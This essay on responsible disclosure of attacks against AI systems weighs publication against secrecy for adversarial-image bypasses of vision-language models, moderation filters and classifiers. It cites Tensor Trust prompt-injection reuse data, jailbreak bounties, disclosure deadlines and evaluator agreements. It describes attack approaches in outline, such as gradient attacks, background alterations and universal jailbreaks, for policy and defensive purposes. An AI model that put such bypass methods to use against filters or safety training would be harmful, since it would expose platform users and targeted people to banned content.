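When an attack is published with code, people who couldn't have invented it can run it. According to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*, research by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute found a strong relationship between the release of code that exploits a software flaw and real attacks using that flaw. Releasing the code before a patch existed seemed to harm companies' security. The researchers warned that the relationship might instead exist because the code helped defenders write anti-virus signatures and so detect more of the attacks.

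Attackers may also use a finding before a fix exists. Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared fully disclosed software flaws with those disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure didn't change the total volume of attacks, but the attacks came earlier and reached more of the potential targets. Earlier attacks are likely to do more damage because fewer targets have installed a patch. In one case, attackers were exploiting a flaw six days after someone posted code for it, according to an SC Media report on a network of decoy systems that the security company Trustwave ran for six months.

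Secrecy doesn't fully solve this problem, because a fix can reveal the flaw. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang found in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (2006) that patching a previously unknown flaw caused a spike in attacks. Attackers can compare the patched program with the old one to see what changed, and AI has made this much faster. Writing for Google's flaw-hunting team, Project Zero, Silvanovich considers it reasonable, though imperfect, to assume that attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as the patch is out (*Policy and Disclosure*, 2026).

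A fix to a moderation filter reveals less. The filter usually runs on the company's own computers, so outsiders see only that a picture that used to get past it no longer does. But if a developer releases corrected weights for an open model, anyone can compare them with the old ones.

Whether a finding transfers to other products depends on the kind of attack. In the tests described earlier, pictures that made a model see the wrong subject often worked on other companies' models, while pictures that defeated safety training or set off a safety classifier rarely worked on other models. A published method can affect more products than a published picture, because an attacker can rerun the method against each new product.

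Finally, some weaknesses have no good fix. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, give the example of a researcher who showed in 2003 how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks. Similarly, no known training method eliminates adversarial examples. However, that general weakness has been public since 2013, so another paper about it adds little risk. Publicity still has some value without a fix, because a company that knows its filter is unreliable can add a human check.

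### What people do with a working attack

The closest thing to direct evidence on the reuse of AI attacks comes from *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), which analysed all 563,349 attack records from the game Tensor Trust between June 2023 and February 2024. Each player protected a virtual bank account with written instructions to a language model and tried to trick other players' models into granting access. Players could read every attack on their own account and see whether it had worked.

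Players were more likely to reuse an attack if it had beaten them. Within a week, they reused against someone else 10.0% of the attacks that had broken their own defence, compared with 0.72% of the attacks that had failed against them and 0.03% of comparable attacks circulating at the time that had never reached them. In one part of the analysis, texts that the attacker had received before first using them made up 8.9% of all attacks but 23.2% of successful ones.

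Players also repaired their defences, but the account's owner returned within a week after only 27% of break-ins. Owners who returned changed the defence in 78% of cases and used the attack or a close variant on someone else in 45%. Attacks of the same family succeeded against a player 52% of the time before that player's defence changed and 22% afterwards. Against other players, they succeeded 25% of the time before the change and 26% afterwards, so one player's repair did not protect the others.

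Most of the copying came from people who were already attacking. Players who had made at least 50 attacks in the previous week were 17.4 percentage points more likely to reuse an attack that had beaten them than one that had failed. For players who had made none, the difference was 0.4 points. Being beaten didn't make players noticeably more likely to attack anyone. Only 6 of the 3,244 attackers used a received text for their first attack, but this is weak evidence about newcomers because only 77 attackers had received an attack before making their first.

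In this game, working examples mostly helped existing attackers and created few new ones. The results may not carry over to image attacks on real products, because the game involved text attacks, virtual money and models from 2023, and attacking others was part of playing. Each player also saw only the attacks on their own account. Publication would reach far more people, but few of them would have just watched the attack work on their own system. There seems to be no similar study of published image attacks.

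Google has reported a few cases of reuse outside games. In January 2025 it described a group that tried publicly available bypass prompts on its chatbot Gemini to get malicious code (Fortune, 2025). Computer Weekly reported that Google had seen only a "handful" of such low-effort attempts, and TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini* reported that they failed. In November 2025 Google wrote that attackers also posed as students or researchers, which requires no published research. In February, Google (2026) said it had not observed direct attacks on leading AI models by the state-backed hacking groups it tracks. Google can report only the attempts it detects, so these accounts would leave out any reuse that succeeded unnoticed.

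### Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis

Shevlane and Dafoe ask how much a publication helps attackers cause harm and how much it helps defenders prevent it. The answer depends on what each side already knows, how well each can use the result, and whether a fix is available.

Publication makes little difference to attackers who could discover a bypass themselves or get it from others, or to those who couldn't use it. The attackers who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the result but not to discover it. For example, a state laboratory could perhaps have developed a new gradient attack itself, and someone who has never written a program couldn't run it from a paper. A competent programmer gains the most. If the researchers also release a simple tool, the beginner gains too.

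How much publication helps defenders depends partly on whether a small change would remove the weakness or it is part of how the system works. It also depends on whether defenders can detect the attack and how much it costs to get a fix to everyone who needs it. A website's owner can change its code once for all users, but building owners have to replace their locks one by one.

Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard a common argument for publishing, that someone else will soon publish the same finding. If every group reasoned that way, all of them would publish, so Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

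Publishing flaws in ordinary software tends to help defenders. Developers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch fully removes the flaw, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so secrecy protects users less.

Shevlane and Dafoe expect AI to be different because its misuse often exploits people's habits instead of computer code. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The fraud worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit that can't be patched. Software that detects synthetic speech would help only partly, since attackers can train their systems to evade it, and using it might mean monitoring ordinary calls. Defenders are also often large technology companies, which could probably discover the results themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication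 harms security on balance in a significant share of AI cases. They don't weigh its other benefits, such as scientific progress.

Researchers who released language models in 2019 argued the opposite. The Grover team, whose model writes fake news articles, said that malicious people could easily build their own and that defenders needed to study the threat. Two students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2, which OpenAI had held back, to show that holding it back was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that some attackers could build their own models but many couldn't, and that all attackers should be considered, not only the most capable.

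Their argument fits bypass findings only in part. Their AI examples are about people using AI to deceive others, whereas a bypass finding concerns a flaw in an AI system. A moderation filter is a program that one company controls, so it is more like software than like people's trust in familiar voices. But sensitivity to small image changes is hard to remove because it is part of how current networks work. Defenders also include organisations without the right security tools, like most of those in the 2020 interviews described earlier, and these may learn much more from a publication than Google or Meta would.

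AI agents add one argument for publishing bypass findings and one against. Silvanovich writes that AI has made it more likely that several parties, including malicious ones, will find the same software flaw. Zorz (2026) reports in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that Anthropic has shortened its disclosure deadlines for the same reason. If agents get equally good at finding ways past image classifiers, keeping a bypass secret will protect people less. However, an agent that can turn a paper into working code also lets less skilled attackers use the published bypass. Nobody seems to have measured how often separate attackers find the same bypass of a VLM, so it isn't clear which effect is larger.

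### Is there a realistic attacker?

Publishing an attack can help attackers only if someone wants to use it. Gilmer and colleagues questioned whether anyone would want to use the most commonly tested kind, in which the attacker starts from a randomly chosen picture and may make only tiny changes. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need an altered picture that people couldn't tell from the original, and didn't find a convincing example.

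The usual example was a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could knock the sign over instead, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle.

They considered upload filters a more realistic target. Someone who posts an intimate picture to harass a person needs the picture to show that person clearly, but doesn't care whether it looks altered. The attacker can crop it, add a large border or draw on it, without having to keep pixel changes within a budget of 8/255.

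Gilmer and colleagues tested a network for reading handwritten digits that Madry and colleagues had adversarially trained. Nobody had yet broken it within its own perturbation budget. When Gilmer and colleagues changed only the background around each digit, with no limit on the size of the change, the network's robust accuracy was 0%. They also drew a randomly placed line across the picture, without using the network's weights or training data. In half the cases, this caused an error within six attempts.

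This criticism weakens both the case for publication and the case against it. If real attackers have no use for changes limited to 8/255, a better attack at that budget helps them little, and showing that a defence fails there doesn't make anyone much safer. The remaining benefit of publication is that it corrects a false scientific claim, which is still worth doing.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's co-authors, took a more favourable view of research on small changes and thought it might later become relevant to security. He also argued that developers should estimate how often attacks will happen, instead of assuming that they never or always do. The LLaVA results described earlier show how this could work. With the robust encoder AdvXLCLIP-L, LLaVA answered 51.9% of questions correctly on ordinary pictures and 25.9% under attack, compared with 54.5% and 0% for the standard encoder. If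 a share $p$ of the pictures is under attack, the two encoders do equally well when

$$2.6\,(1-p) = 25.9\,p,$$

which gives $p$ = 9.1%. The robust encoder gives more correct answers overall only if attackers alter more than about one picture in eleven. Few services are likely to face that many attacks. The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, though, and a single successful attack on an agent that can spend its user's money may cost more than many wrong answers.

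The number of plausible attackers has probably grown since 2018. In 2024 Carlini argued that the more widely companies use machine-learning models, the more likely it is that someone will want to break them. One of the newer scenarios is the false-alarm attack on safety classifiers, which works only if people share the altered photographs. Visible damage would therefore be a disadvantage, but most people who see the photograph have no original to compare it with, so the attacker only has to avoid making it look suspicious.

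### An open research model and a deployed filter

Suppose one group of researchers has found a gradient attack that breaks a published defence for CLIP. Another group has found a reliable way to get banned pictures past one platform's moderation filter. The same questions give different answers for the two findings:

| Question | Attack on the open research model | Bypass of the deployed filter |
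|---|---|---|
| What do attackers already know? | The weights, the defence's code and many similar attacks | Probably little about this filter, unless they have found the same bypass |
| Who could use the finding? | People with some programming skill, few of whom have a reason to | Anyone who wants to post banned pictures and can follow the instructions |
| What do defenders learn? | The defence is weaker than its developers reported | Their filter has a particular gap |
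| Is there a fix? | A partial one, usually at some cost in accuracy | Often a partial one, such as retraining or an extra check |
| Can the fix reach everyone? | No, because people keep old copies of the model | Yes, if the company runs the filter on its own computers |

The company can start fixing its filter after a private report, and the public doesn't need the details for that. So the last two rows don't favour publishing the filter bypass, even though the platform can fix its filter and nobody can recall an open model. All the researchers and developers who might rely on the broken CLIP defence need to know about it, and nobody can reach them all privately because there is no list of them.

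Publishing the filter bypass immediately could still help if it sped up the company's fix enough to outweigh any increase in the bypass's use. If $u$ banned pictures a day get through because of the bypass, and the fix takes $t$ days, the total is $u \times t$. For example, if the researchers tell only the company, the fix might take 40 days, with 100 pictures a day getting through because a few people have found the same bypass. The total is then 4,000. If the researchers publish at once and the fix comes about 2.4 times as fast, as in the software study by Arora and colleagues, it takes about 17 days. But if 1,000 pictures a day get through during that time, the total is about 17,000.

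All of these numbers except the 2.4 are made up, but the rule is general. Immediate publication reduces the total only if it increases use of the bypass by a smaller factor than it speeds up the fix. In this example, fewer than 240 pictures a day would have to get through. If the company ignores the private report, $t$ could be very long, and public pressure may be the only way to shorten it. If no fix is possible, publication can't shorten $t$ and helps only if it leads the platform or its users to rely less on the filter.

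Once a platform's fix works, details of the bypass are less useful for attacking that platform and may help other companies check their own filters. They can also help people attack any filter that still has the same gap.

Publishing a gradient attack on an open classifier such as Llama Guard 3 Vision can also help attackers. Developers can build the classifier into their products, so the attack may bypass those products too, and no single company can fix them all.

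## How bypass findings are disclosed

Researchers who find a bypass can tell the developer first, delay publication, or leave out the parts that an attacker would need. Under most disclosure policies, the researcher notifies the developer privately and publishes after a deadline. This works well for a flaw that one company can fix within weeks, but less well for altered pictures that mislead many companies' models, because no company knows how to stop them entirely.

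| Option | What it protects | What it costs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private notice only | Users, while the developer works on a fix | Nobody else can check the finding or take precautions | The developer ignores the report, or attackers find the same bypass |
| Notice, then publication after a fixed wait | Users at first, and later the public's right to know | Attackers learn of an unfixed flaw if the developer misses the date | A fix takes too long, or someone publishes early |
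| Results without working examples | Users, from people who could only copy an attack | Other researchers can't reproduce the result | The description is enough to rebuild the attack |
| Code on request | Users, while other researchers can still check the work | Someone has to judge every request, and researchers without an employer may lose out | A recipient leaks the code or lied about their purpose |
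| Full release | Reproducibility | Attackers get a working tool | Products in use still have the flaw |

Researchers can also combine these options. For example, someone who has found a way past a moderation filter might tell the company today, publish the failure rate in 60 days and share the code only with other moderation teams.

### Deadlines are getting shorter

Fixed waiting periods come from software security. Project Zero used to give software makers 90 days to fix a flaw, plus 30 days for users to install the patch. In November 2026 Silvanovich announced that Project Zero had dropped the extra 30 days and would shorten the deadline in stages. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published three days later, set shorter deadlines for flaws it reports to others. For flaws in AI systems, the nonprofit evaluator Transluce gives developers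 60 days under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in August 2026.

| Organisation reporting the flaw | Deadline in late 2026 | Announced change |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days | 60 days from 2 February 2027, 30 days from 3 January 2028 |
| Anthropic | 90 days | From 1 January 2027, 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws, 45 days for others |
| Transluce | 60 days, or longer by agreement if the developer is making an effort | None |

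The shorter deadlines exist because the chance that someone else finds the same flaw grows over time. If that chance were 1% per day (a made-up figure), the cumulative chance would be 26% after 30 days and 60% after 90.

After a patch, Anthropic will still wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, whereas Project Zero has dropped its extra wait because patches reveal so much about the flaws they fix. The difference matters most for open models, whose users have to download the new weights themselves.

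Software makers warned Project Zero that short deadlines could make them fix reported flaws ahead of worse ones. A company with 30 days to fix an image filter might also block only the researcher's example pictures. Transluce's policy allows it to withhold some examples to check for this. If the new filter catches 98 of 100 altered pictures the company has seen but only 30 of 100 it hasn't, the bypass method still works.

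Project Zero now publishes on the deadline whether or not the maker has fixed the flaw, partly because the two often had to negotiate over what counted as fixed. Researchers and makers would probably argue even more about VLMs, since they might disagree over whether cutting an attack's success rate from 60% to 20% is a fix. A set publication date lets researchers publish without settling this first.

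Some software projects have gone further and dropped secrecy for minor flaws. curl, a widely used program for transferring data, now handles low- and medium-severity flaws in public and invites comments on its assessments (Stenberg, 2026, *Scrutinize our assessments*). Project Zero ignores severity when it sets disclosure deadlines, because attackers are as likely to find a severe flaw as a minor one. But they can do less harm with a minor flaw, so curl's approach seems reasonable for an attack on a research model that few products use.

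### When many developers share a flaw

Altered images that mislead one company's model often mislead others, so reporting a flaw to only one developer leaves users of the other models exposed. However, a leak becomes more likely as more developers are told. If 20 companies know about a flaw and each has a hypothetical 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 33%.

Space Rogue (2026) complained in *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn't Security Research* that a security company had published details of a serious software flaw about six hours early, before the maker had released its patch. Space Rogue's employer had used its advance notice to prepare protections for customers.

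In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) expects many more disclosures involving several parties, because people are using AI to search the same widely shared code for flaws. VLM developers similarly share pretrained vision encoders. When Transluce thinks a flaw will transfer, it may tell other affected developers and the platforms that host their models.

In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than security, and a centre to pass reports to everyone affected. The centre would spare researchers having to find a contact at every company. But it would hold unpublished attacks that criminals would want to steal, and it still couldn't reach everyone who has downloaded an open model.

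### When there is no fix

Waiting before publication helps only if the developer can use the time. Transluce therefore treats a flaw as a security vulnerability only if people widely agree that it is undesirable, malicious people could soon use it to cause real harm, and a specific, feasible fix exists. For most other flaws, it decides case by case whether to give developers advance notice, based on whether they are likely to fix the problem in time and whether publicity would help customers choose safer products without helping attackers much.

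These rules would normally call for private notice and a 60-day limit for a gap in one company's moderation filter that retraining could close. They wouldn't call for these steps for the general sensitivity of VLMs to small image changes, because nobody has a complete fix.

The policy is less clear about universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get past a model's safety rules on many kinds of request. It lists them as security vulnerabilities, but a developer may be able to block one without fixing the weakness behind it.

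When software is hard to update, Anthropic agrees on a longer disclosure schedule with its maker. Natalie Silvanovich of Google's Project Zero wants makers to plan other protections instead, though Project Zero has made rare exceptions to its disclosure deadline, such as for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown. For an image filter, people could check images until the flaw is fixed.

Transluce may indefinitely withhold the details of a dangerous bypass of an open model that nobody can patch. It can still report publicly that the model fails.

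### Two releases from 2026

Jia and colleagues chose full release of their attack on commercial models. Their abstract links to the public code and states no conditions on its use. The abstract and introduction don't mention any safeguards on the release or any notice to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

There is a good case for releasing this code, since earlier papers had already described the general method. But notifying companies privately first is little trouble for researchers in a case like this. About two months passed between the tests in August and publication in October, long enough for a company to add an attack to its own tests before the code is public.

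In June, Florida International University announced an attack called JaiLIP, which its researchers had already presented at a 2025 conference. Zimmerman reports that the attack's altered pictures nearly doubled the number of harmful responses from BLIP-2, the model tested. The article links to the paper but contains no code or settings. Its advice to businesses is to limit the sensitive information they give to AI systems, restrict who can use those systems and check their security measures.

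The article doesn't mention notifying BLIP-2's developer. BLIP-2 is an open model from 2023, so notifying the developer couldn't have led to a fix for every existing copy. More seriously, the article opens by warning readers about their "business's AI agent" but names only BLIP-2, which is widely used for research. A business owner can't tell whether their own product has the weakness.

Researchers who don't want to release an attack can still publish the model's responses and scores, as the *VisInject* researchers did.

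### Safe harbour, conference rules and bounties

A researcher who sends a thousand altered pictures to a commercial model can look like an attacker, and the company might close their account or threaten legal action. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre and colleagues, proposes two voluntary commitments for companies. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith research that follows established disclosure practices, and a technical one would protect researchers from losing their accounts.

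The proposal's most important condition is that companies shouldn't be the sole judges of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their terms at the time. Otherwise a company could withdraw the protection from anyone whose findings it disliked. But someone has to check who is asking for protection, because some attackers pose as students or researchers, as Google has reported.

Transluce may publish findings without advance notice if a developer has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. This gives companies a reason to offer a safe harbour.

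New laws may not fill the gap in legal protection for researchers. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) found no safe harbour for AI-assisted security research in any of ten US state bills on advanced AI, which regulate developers. The finding concerns people who use AI to look for flaws, not people who test AI models, but a researcher who tests a model with pictures altered by an AI agent does both.

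Conferences also influence disclosure, because researchers want their papers accepted. In 2025 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy expected authors to notify the makers of affected systems, and considered 45 to 90 days between notification and publication reasonable. USENIX Security expected authors to share code and data or justify withholding them. NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, asked about safeguards for models and data with a high risk of misuse, but that question didn't mention attack code. Organisers revise these rules every year, so authors need to check the current call for papers.

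Bounties pay researchers to report flaws privately. In 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks related to biological or chemical dangers. An altered picture that makes a model mistake a clock tower for a skier wouldn't have qualified for either. OpenAI required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement, so they gave up the freedom to publish. Google's AI bounty programme excluded jailbreaks that year and directed people to report them through its products. Bounty terms change often, and the scope and secrecy rules matter as much as the payment to a researcher who hopes to publish.

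### Publication terms for outside evaluators

Some evaluators now work inside AI companies, with access to models and records that outsiders can't see. In exchange, they accept limits on what they can publish. Similar limits would determine what the public learned if such an evaluator found an image bypass, though their current projects don't involve altered images.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun working with employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the redactions must fall within preset categories, and Anthropic decides whether they do.

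OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November with four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. Some details of the terms differ between evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce sets out its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

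| Evaluator and company | What the company can keep out of the public report | What the evaluator can say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Sensitive information in the agreed categories | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions |
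| Transluce at OpenAI | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI | Whether the restrictions affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI declined |

If an evaluator working under Transluce's terms found an image bypass in an unreleased model, it could not publish that result, but the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would get the full findings.

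Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. An evaluator can study this material and publish reasoned conclusions about it. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) adds that working inside a company allows deeper assessments under stronger security controls. This is a good argument for redacting the working details of a bypass that the company hasn't yet fixed.

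Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators publish, out of concern for trade secrets. This is a worry because a company with an interest in the result would control part of the evidence.

The redactions can be extensive. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR described which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but can't check it.

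Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. Evaluators' limited access to company employees adds to the problem. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

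Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. Such an explanation helps readers decide when to give less weight to a heavily redacted report, but it doesn't replace the missing evidence. GovAI recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate disputes. For bypass findings, an agreement could also set a date for publishing the redacted details, since most of them become less dangerous once the company has fixed the flaw.

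### What a responsible report contains

Several results described earlier are hard to interpret because of missing test dates or model versions, or because they depend heavily on the scoring rule. A responsible report gives these details and also explains what the researchers told the developer and what they withheld. Here is a made-up example for a bypass of a commercial moderation service:

| Part | Example |
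|---|---|
| Threat model | The attacker wants banned pictures to pass. They can submit pictures and see the verdict, but have no access to the model's weights. They may make visible changes as long as people still recognise the banned content. |
| Versions and dates | We tested the service from 3 to 7 August 2026. The company doesn't publish version numbers. |
| Scoring rule | We used 100 pictures that the service had flagged before we altered them. An attack succeeded if the service passed the altered picture and at least two of three people still recognised the banned content. |
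| Result and limits | The attack succeeded on 62 of 100 pictures. We tested one type of content and one service, without the human review that a platform might add. |
| Notice given | We told the company on 10 August. It retrained the filter on 2 September. On 5 September, 9 of 50 altered pictures that we hadn't shared with the company still passed. |
| Material withheld | We are withholding the pictures and the code because the fix is incomplete. Other moderation teams can request them, and we will review this decision in six months. |
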